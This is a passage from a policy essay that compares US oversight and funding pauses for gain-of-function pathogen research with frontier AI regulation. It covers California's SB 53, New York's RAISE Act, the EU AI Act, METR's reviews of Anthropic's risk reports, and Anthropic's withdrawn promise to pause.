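The 2026 policy narrows the gap at universities. Any institution that receives federal life-science money must now check all its research, whoever funds it, against the definitions. Once a year, it must report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF research to its main federal funder. It is "strongly encouraged" but not required to prevent the DGOF research. If the Boston University coronavirus study took place today and met the definition, the university would have to report it to the government, though perhaps months after the experiment had ended.

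Companies with no federal funding are only encouraged to adopt similar procedures. They are warned that failure to do so "may affect future eligibility" for grants and contracts, but a firm that never intends to apply for either can ignore the warning.

### What the AI laws require and penalise

The leading AI developers resemble that firm. They pay for their own training runs and mostly evaluate their own models, and no government can discipline them by cancelling a grant. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have instead imposed duties by law, which apply regardless of who funds the work.

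| Law | Main duties | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; disclose information to a new state office | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
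| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and keep models secure; under the code, adopt a safety framework and report on each model to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The law lets each company set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework. It also protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law makes companies' voluntary promises enforceable, which is a real improvement on 2023, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

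AI companies revise their own thresholds, but a university can't rewrite the definition of DGOF research when one of its projects comes close to meeting it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy since the previous report. There may be good reasons for such changes, and California requires a company to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

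The fines in the two American laws are small for the companies concerned. For the smallest company that meets SB 53's revenue test, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A five-year bar on federal life-science funding would hurt a university far more, and that prospect makes universities cautious even when detection is unlikely. An AI company might worry less about the fine than about the publicity or a private lawsuit citing the violation.

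The European penalties are much stronger. The AI Act's duties bind every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Signing the code of practice is one way to show compliance, but it is voluntary, and Meta declined. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers and order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Such an order is the closest equivalent in AI to taking away a grant, but it comes after the model exists, and the company could still use the model internally.

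The code is also the only one of these instruments that pushes companies to use outside testing. Its signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless a new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. None of the three regimes makes a company ask permission before training a model, so none has an equivalent of the P3CO review group.

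### What METR could and could not do

Anthropic has no official reviewer, so it has invited METR to review it. METR's reviews during 2026 are the best available evidence of how well this arrangement works, and some of the results are impressive.

In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR then published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. A P3CO reviewer could have asked for changes to a weak argument in much the same way, but the public would probably never have seen the first version.

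The terms of the next review were less reassuring. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report of August, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers can take some comfort from that, but when a company can veto a review, readers can't tell how many critical ones were never published. HHS had the same difficulty with proposals that NIH did not refer.

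METR had much better access for the November reviews. From 12 August to 29 October, it saw internal training data and scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

This access allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The company's policy sets a threshold at which AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the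 true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately reflected the company's central estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. No outsider could have established that from the published report.

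At the start of November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. The next day, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the unredacted report. Four days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, citing its own forecast rather than METR's findings. It may have been about to do so anyway, but by then it would have been awkward to keep saying that the threshold had not been met.

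METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also has clear limits, because its redactions leave readers largely with the analysis of benchmark scores, which is the weaker part. That analysis puts recent progress at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team settled on about 2, partly because of evidence they can't show, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

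The qualifications are also easily lost in retelling. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks with gradable results. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but does not limit the claim to such tasks.

METR's access depends on Anthropic's goodwill, since the company could decline any individual request. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it examined records, as GAO did. It also reported in November on models from July, a long delay for a review of how fast the field was changing. METR imposes no penalty when it finds that a threshold has been crossed. The consequences depend on Anthropic's policy, which no longer includes the company's original promise to pause.

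In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), saying the material could help other developers go faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

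Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. If the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was investigating, much as publishing the full methods of the H5N1 papers might have helped someone make a dangerous virus. But this is an argument only against publishing the pages. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, responded the same day by asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

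HHS already reports its DURC projects to the White House, which is roughly confidential disclosure, and GAO found this inadequate because the public learned too little. Byrne's committee is asking Anthropic for a similar level of disclosure, and so far has had to rely on the company's consent.

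## What the 2014–2017 funding pause achieved

A pause stops risky work until someone has judged it, unlike disclosure, which lets the work continue while outsiders judge it. The US government began its funding pause in October 2014 and expected it to end within a year, but it lasted more than three.

### The 2014 incidents and the terms of the pause

The government paused funding after a series of mistakes at its own laboratories. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) recounts how staff shipped live anthrax bacteria in samples that should have been inactivated, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier, and contaminated cultures of a mild bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain. None of these incidents involved an enhanced pathogen. But NIH and the CDC were supposed to have some of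 the best safety procedures in the country, and if their staff could mix up samples, staff at any laboratory could do the same.

Scientists split into two camps. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative, credible assessment of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. Scientists for Science, whose members included the leaders of both H5N1 studies, replied that such work was essential and could be done safely. They added that risk-benefit analyses are hard to get right because research often produces unexpected results.

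The U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause on 17 October. Agencies would release no new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy.

In November, the U.S. Government (2014) published a list of answers explaining the details of the pause. The pause covered every influenza virus, including mild ones. It didn't cover computer modelling, work with isolated genes, or tests of natural viruses that were unlikely to enhance them. Among experiments already under way, the government stopped those it funded by contract but asked scientists with grants to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project in writing if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".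 Epstein points out that, because of the word "urgently", a necessary project that could wait for the new policy didn't qualify.

Published counts of the affected projects differ. NIH first identified 18 that might be covered and wrote to their lead scientists, warning that the number could change. In December 2017 its director, Francis Collins, told reporters that the pause had stopped 21 studies and that 10 of them had later received money through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. About 11 studies therefore remained paused.

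### The dispute over the pause

Two microbiologists, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, objected to the pause within weeks in *Vagueness and Costs of the Pause on Gain-of-Function (GOF) Experiments on Pathogens* (2014), calling pauses "blunt instruments". They thought the government should have held a serious discussion before stopping the work. The government's advisory board, the NSABB, could have spent the previous two years on the question but hadn't met.

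Imperiale and Casadevall objected that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" was vague. The enzyme that copies an RNA virus's genes makes errors, so each new copy of the virus carries about one mutation. Any virologist growing the virus could reasonably anticipate that some of these mutations would give it a new function. A cautious scientist might then stop growing the virus at all, although a mutant is very unlikely to take over unless the experiment selects for it. Imperiale and Casadevall wanted officials to consider an experiment's purpose before deciding whether to pause it.

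Imperiale and Casadevall also described harms that were easy to overlook. Scientists badly needed mice or other rodents that could catch MERS and SARS viruses, in order to test drugs and vaccines. This required adapting the viruses to a new host, so the work fell under the pause, even though human viruses often become less virulent as they adapt to other species. Graduate students and young researchers couldn't wait for the pause to end, so they would move to other projects and the laboratory would lose their skills. Newcomers might avoid a field that, by the authors' count, the government had now interrupted three times. Imperiale and Casadevall therefore worried more about stopping existing projects than about delaying new ones.

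Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) made the case for the halt in the same journal on the same day, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They stressed that surveillance, vaccine development and nearly all research on infectious disease could continue. They also argued that, because money and scientists' time are limited, stopping an experiment loses only what it would have added beyond the next-best use of the same resources. The research that replaced the experiments might also produce the kind of unforeseeable discoveries that proponents often mentioned.

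A more practical dispute was whether the experiments had already helped. Imperiale and Casadevall cited work showing that mutations found in gain-of-function studies were guiding surveillance and the choice of vaccine strains. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. One mutation that experts treated as a warning sign appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic strain without making them more virulent or transmissible. No one had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance, so no one could show that using these mutations improved predictions.

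Neither reply addresses the students and the rodent models. Such a project could get an exemption, but only after an agency head agreed that it was urgent. According to a commentary in Scientific American, researchers had first raised the risks a decade earlier, the conversation had stalled, and the pause finally gave people a chance to have it.

### Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted the debate to be quantitative, and they offered an illustrative calculation for work on virulent, transmissible influenza. It multiplies the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic by the number of people the pandemic would kill.

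One estimate of the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic started with accident records. American laboratories registered to handle select agents had reported 4 infections at biosafety level 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. One simulation put the chance that an infected worker would set off uncontrolled spread at 10 to 20%, while simpler models gave 5 to 60%. For the death toll, the estimate assumed that a new strain would infect as large a share of the world as past influenza pandemics had and would kill 1 to 60% of those infected. The upper figure is roughly the share of deaths among known human cases of H5N1.

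| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

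The paper gives expected deaths of 2,000 to 1.4 million. "Expected" deaths are an average over many imagined years, nearly all of them without a pandemic and a very few catastrophic. The paper also lists 2 million as the lowest death toll of a pandemic, which must be an error, because the inputs give about 17 million and only that figure fits an expected toll of 2,000.

A second set of records, from NIAID's laboratories, gave a higher risk. Staff there had 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work by one person. Lipsitch and Inglesby used that rate to estimate between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths for each year of one person's full-time work.

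They said their figures might be too high because most of these experiments take place in laboratories with more protection than ordinary BSL-3, and because a virus that spreads among ferrets, the usual stand-in for people, may not spread among people. The figures might also be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels and the records came only from the United States.

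### Fouchier's estimate

Ron Fouchier had said he preferred no numbers to ridiculous ones, but in January 2015 he published a risk estimate for his own facility in Rotterdam, to which ten people had access. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he calculated that an infection there would spread to someone outside less than once every 33 billion years.

He started from the same accident records and reduced the estimated risk at each step. None of the 4 infections had involved a virus, so he put the rate for viruses at less than 1 in the whole period. He also counted people instead of laboratories, which gave fewer than 1 infection per 70,000 person-years of access. He divided the risk by 10 because his staff worked through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets and took other precautions. He then cut it by 65% for vaccination, and cut what remained by 80% for antiviral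 drugs. He assumed that if someone did become infected, vaccination and treatment would reduce the virus they gave off 100-fold, and quarantine would reduce their contacts from about 100 people to one at most. Finally, he halved the chance of spread because the viruses were adapted to ferrets.

The two estimates of one facility's yearly risk differ by a factor of about 40 million. The factors in the table below multiply to give the whole gap. The replies are from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

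| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded infection involved a virus | 4 | A short record with no cases doesn't show that the risk is low |
| Ten people have access, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | People with access differ greatly in how long they spend inside |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
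| Vaccination of staff | 3 | The accident records already include vaccinated staff |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Someone has to notice the exposure, and the drug may not work on an altered virus |
| An infected worker gives off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number |
| Weaker spread than pandemic influenza | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what could spread in people |

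The first reply is stronger than it looks. Statisticians can set a rough upper limit on the rate of an event nobody has observed by dividing 3 by the number of observations. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is about 0.15%, only slightly below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

The larger problem with Fouchier's calculation is that it multiplies the effects of his safeguards as if each would fail independently. If nobody notices an infection, neither antiviral drugs nor quarantine will be used. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a simulation in which an infection went undetected around 5 to 15% of the time. Even at 5%, quarantine can't reduce the overall risk more than 20-fold, however well it works on detected infections. In all three recent accidents at the CDC, someone had taken dangerous material out of the high-containment laboratory believing it was safe,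 so the precautions inside could no longer help.

Fouchier had a stronger case when he objected to using an average laboratory to judge an unusually careful one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should give some credit for better precautions. Fouchier also noted that natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, a risk of roughly 3% a year, far above even the high estimate for a single laboratory. But laboratory risk adds to the natural risk, and it grows with the number of laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, a 2026 paper, reports that as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, the combined risk from 14 laboratories would be about 0.14% to 1.7% a year.

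The argument about ferrets created a problem for Fouchier. If viruses adapted to ferrets spread poorly in people, the experiments are safer, but they also reveal less about which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a hypothetical case in which a quarter of the enhanced strains were dangerous to humans and the rest were weakened. The risk would fall by three-quarters but still be very high, and health officials who acted on the results would target the wrong virus three times out of four.

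### Gryphon's assessment and the board's advice

Both sides said they wanted impartial assessors to settle such questions. NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which delivered its assessment to the NSABB in April 2016. The assessment was about 1,000 pages long, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

Gryphon assessed accidents quantitatively, deliberate misuse partly quantitatively, and benefits qualitatively. Even for accidents, it mostly estimated how much riskier an enhanced virus would be than a natural one, not how likely an accident was. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), written by two Gryphon staff members, explains that too much basic data was missing. Researchers could have collected it, but nobody had. The pause did not fill that gap, because halting experiments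 doesn't reveal how often people make mistakes in laboratories.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) nevertheless derives an absolute figure from the report, taking it to suggest that accidents in this research in the United States have a 0.002 to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. It doubles that figure to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four to cover the rest of the world, assuming that a quarter of the work is American. The result is 0.016 to 0.8% a year, which is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers than to Fouchier's. The range still spans a factor of 50, and the allowance for misuse is the least certain part. *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis, suggests that the risk of accidents may be easier to measure than the risk of deliberate misuse.

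In May 2016, the NSABB proposed extra review for a small class of research that it called "gain-of-function research of concern". It defined the class in words and set no numerical limit on risk. It could hardly have set one with the evidence it had, because a limit on the yearly chance of a pandemic is of little use if assessors can't estimate that chance. Gryphon also hadn't expressed the benefits in a form that anyone could subtract from the risks. And nobody had decided beforehand what level of risk the public should accept, so even a precise estimate wouldn't have settled which experiments to allow.

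### Risk thresholds for AI

The episode is a good test of the proposal to base AI thresholds on risk. Suppose the government had refused to fund any influenza experiment with more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of starting a pandemic. Its decision would have depended almost entirely on whose risk estimate it used. Fouchier's estimate put the risk at his facility about 30,000 times below that limit, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's put the risk at a typical laboratory at least 100 times above it.

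Koessler and colleagues anticipate this difficulty for AI and warn that a strict risk limit gives a company a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Estimates of AI risk are also less reliable than estimates of laboratory risk, which can draw on some accident records. Koessler and colleagues therefore think a risk threshold should inform, but not determine, a company's capability thresholds and its decisions about releasing particular models.

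A written risk limit is still useful under this arrangement because it commits the company to a view of how much risk is acceptable before it has a finished model to sell. That makes it harder to justify a result afterwards as tolerable. Whoever writes the limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make these choices. The officials who ran the funding pause never made them explicitly during its three years.

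However, the proposal wouldn't end the dispute over estimates. A company that uses a risk model to set its capability threshold can build in optimistic assumptions, and they would be harder to spot there than in Fouchier's letter, where a reader can follow every step. Publishing the model's steps would let critics challenge them one by one, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did.

### What the pause produced

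The government had allowed six months for deliberation and three for writing a policy. Deliberation took about 19 months and the policy another 19. Imperiale and Casadevall had correctly doubted that the committees could finish within months. On 19 December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) again made scientists eligible for new and continuing funds.

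The pause's main product was the P3CO review. Collins described it as "just a way of regularizing the process", since NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause. Epstein's history supports that description. The health department had required special review for certain H5N1 experiments since 2013, with the same basic design: a description of the work that triggers review, a set of principles it must satisfy, and a decision above the level of the funding agency. The pause led the department to extend this design to other pathogens that might cause a pandemic. That was a real gain, but officials could probably have achieved it without pausing funding.

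The one substantive change in the 2017 framework was to require that the benefits justify the risks, which the 2013 principles hadn't explicitly done. Richard Ebright thought this was still too weak because the benefits didn't have to be greater than the risks. Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" but saw a flaw in its requirement that no safer method be able to answer the same question. A scientist can always meet that requirement by wording the question narrowly. For example, only the dangerous experiment will answer whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets.

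The government allowed the research to restart once it had adopted a new oversight policy, so the work could resume before anyone had tried the policy out. Inglesby would have kept the pause until officials had shown that the new system worked. His objection looks sound in hindsight, because the P3CO reviewers saw so few cases.

Both H5N1 teams prepared to return to their experiments. Yoshihiro Kawaoka told CIDRAP that his group had been studying, without live virus, changes that might help bird flu infect mammals, and would now propose testing how those changes affect virus replication. Fouchier hoped to resubmit proposals that the pause had put on hold. On the day the pause ended, officials still hadn't decided what to do about a handful of influenza and MERS studies, according to the *Science* report *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

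Whether the pause made anyone safer depends on the disputed risk estimates. If 11 studies stopped for about three years, and each carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated for a laboratory, the pause prevented roughly a 0.3 to 4% chance of a pandemic. That would be an enormous benefit for so small an interruption. But the figure is surely too high, because their estimate was for highly virulent, transmissible influenza and the paused studies were more varied. On Fouchier's figures, the pause prevented almost no risk. Covid didn't end the disagreement. Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, thought the pandemic had validated some of both camps' arguments.

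### The suspensions of 2025

The second halt, which followed President Trump's executive order of May 2025, was broader and much stricter than the 2014 pause. It covered all kinds of pathogens, where the earlier pause had covered three groups of viruses. NIH announced in June that it would accept no requests for exceptions and gave scientists until the end of the month to search their own projects for anything it had missed.

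Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, reported that more than 40 awards had been suspended, citing *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post*. The group itself counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. A letter from NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed 172 more awards that the agency might suspend. These totals come from the press and an organisation that opposed the suspensions, so they are less reliable than Collins's figures for the earlier pause.

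Imperiale and Casadevall feared in 2014 that cautious scientists would read a vague phrase too widely. In 2025 Memoli, a senior official, did so with the tuberculosis projects. Tuberculosis already makes more than 10 million people ill each year, and most of the suspended projects used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system. NIH had flagged 12 of them under the order's clause on research that makes an agent resist treatment. Its reviewers had judged nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies safe, but Memoli overrode them, according to the *Washington Post* report that the group cites.

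The government also did less during the 2025 pause than during the 2014 one. The 2014 pause included two public symposia, an outside assessment and published drafts, whereas the 2025 order only directed officials to rewrite the policy within months. The new policy came late, and NIH kept the flagged projects on hold even after its release. By then, a scientist whose grant stopped in the summer of 2025 had lost a year, with no exemption to apply for.

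### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set a better condition for ending a pause. Training could restart only when the required safeguards existed, whereas the government only had to publish a document to end its funding pause.

The promise seems never to have stopped a training run, and that may have been its best result. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it needed those filters to meet its own ASL-3 standard. It says the policy also encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months.

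Anthropic gave up the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its announcement doesn't mention the promise or its removal, but it explains why the company no longer wanted to bind itself in this way. Anthropic had found its thresholds ambiguous, and the government help it had hoped for by the time its models reached the higher ones hadn't come. Some of the safeguards it had in mind for those levels might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

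A company that promises to pause until it has safeguards it can't build alone has in effect promised to pause until others help. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining the higher levels loosely enough that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also replaced some firm commitments with public goals and grades its own progress toward them.

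A critic can answer that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Anthropic's promise was meant for a time when competitors were racing ahead and governments were not acting, but Anthropic dropped it before having to sacrifice much to keep it. If other companies followed Anthropic in making such a promise, they may also follow it in dropping one. Staff who want to slow down also have a much weaker case when they can cite only a goal that the company sets and grades itself, rather than a rule that forbids the next training run.

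Anthropic's argument is strongest against stopping alone. If one careful developer halts and the others don't, dangerous models arrive almost as soon, and the careful developer has less say in how the industry treats them. The argument assumes that rivals would neither slow down nor feel pressure to explain why they hadn't. It also doesn't apply to a conditional promise, under which a company would stop if the other leading developers stopped too and let outsiders verify it.

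### A funder's pause and a pause among competitors

The 2014 pause was easy to impose because the US government controlled the funding. All its agencies stopped funding the work on the same day, so no American university fell behind another that kept its grant. The government didn't have to inspect laboratories to see whether new funding had gone out. Leading AI companies have no common funder that could impose a pause, and each would have to trust that the others had stopped.

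Virologists had tried something closer to an AI pause two years earlier. In January 2012, the leaders of the two H5N1 teams and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day halt on making H5N1 viruses more transmissible between mammals. They extended it, and it lasted a year. By the end, three leading researchers argued that the conditions for resuming had been met in some countries and nearly met in others, which suggests it would have been hard to keep everyone paused until every government was ready.

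Competitors kept a voluntary halt for six times as long as they had promised, which is encouraging. But the field was small, and most of the people able to do the work had signed. A virologist who broke the agreement would also have gained little, because scientists get credit for such work by publishing it. An AI company could train a model in secret and profit from using it internally. There are also few companies at the frontier of AI, which would make a pause easier to negotiate but not easier to verify.

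A long pause would harm AI companies more than it harmed virologists. An influenza study that waits three years can usually still be done, but three years is longer than the time between Anthropic's first safety policy and its rewrite. A company that missed its competitors' progress over such a period might never catch up, so before agreeing to stop, it would want a definite end date, or at least a definite condition for resuming work. But developers could learn far more during a pause than the virologists did, by testing their existing models, improving safeguards and collecting the records of failures that Gryphon had wanted from laboratories.

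The exemptions would be the hardest part of the pause to copy for AI. In 2014 the head of an agency, who had no stake in one laboratory beating another, decided which projects were urgent and let nearly half of the paused projects continue. Every AI developer could make a plausible case for an exemption, for instance that it needed a stronger model to find security flaws before attackers did. If each company judged its own case, the pause would soon end. Someone outside the companies would have to decide, with enough access to know what each was training and the authority to refuse.
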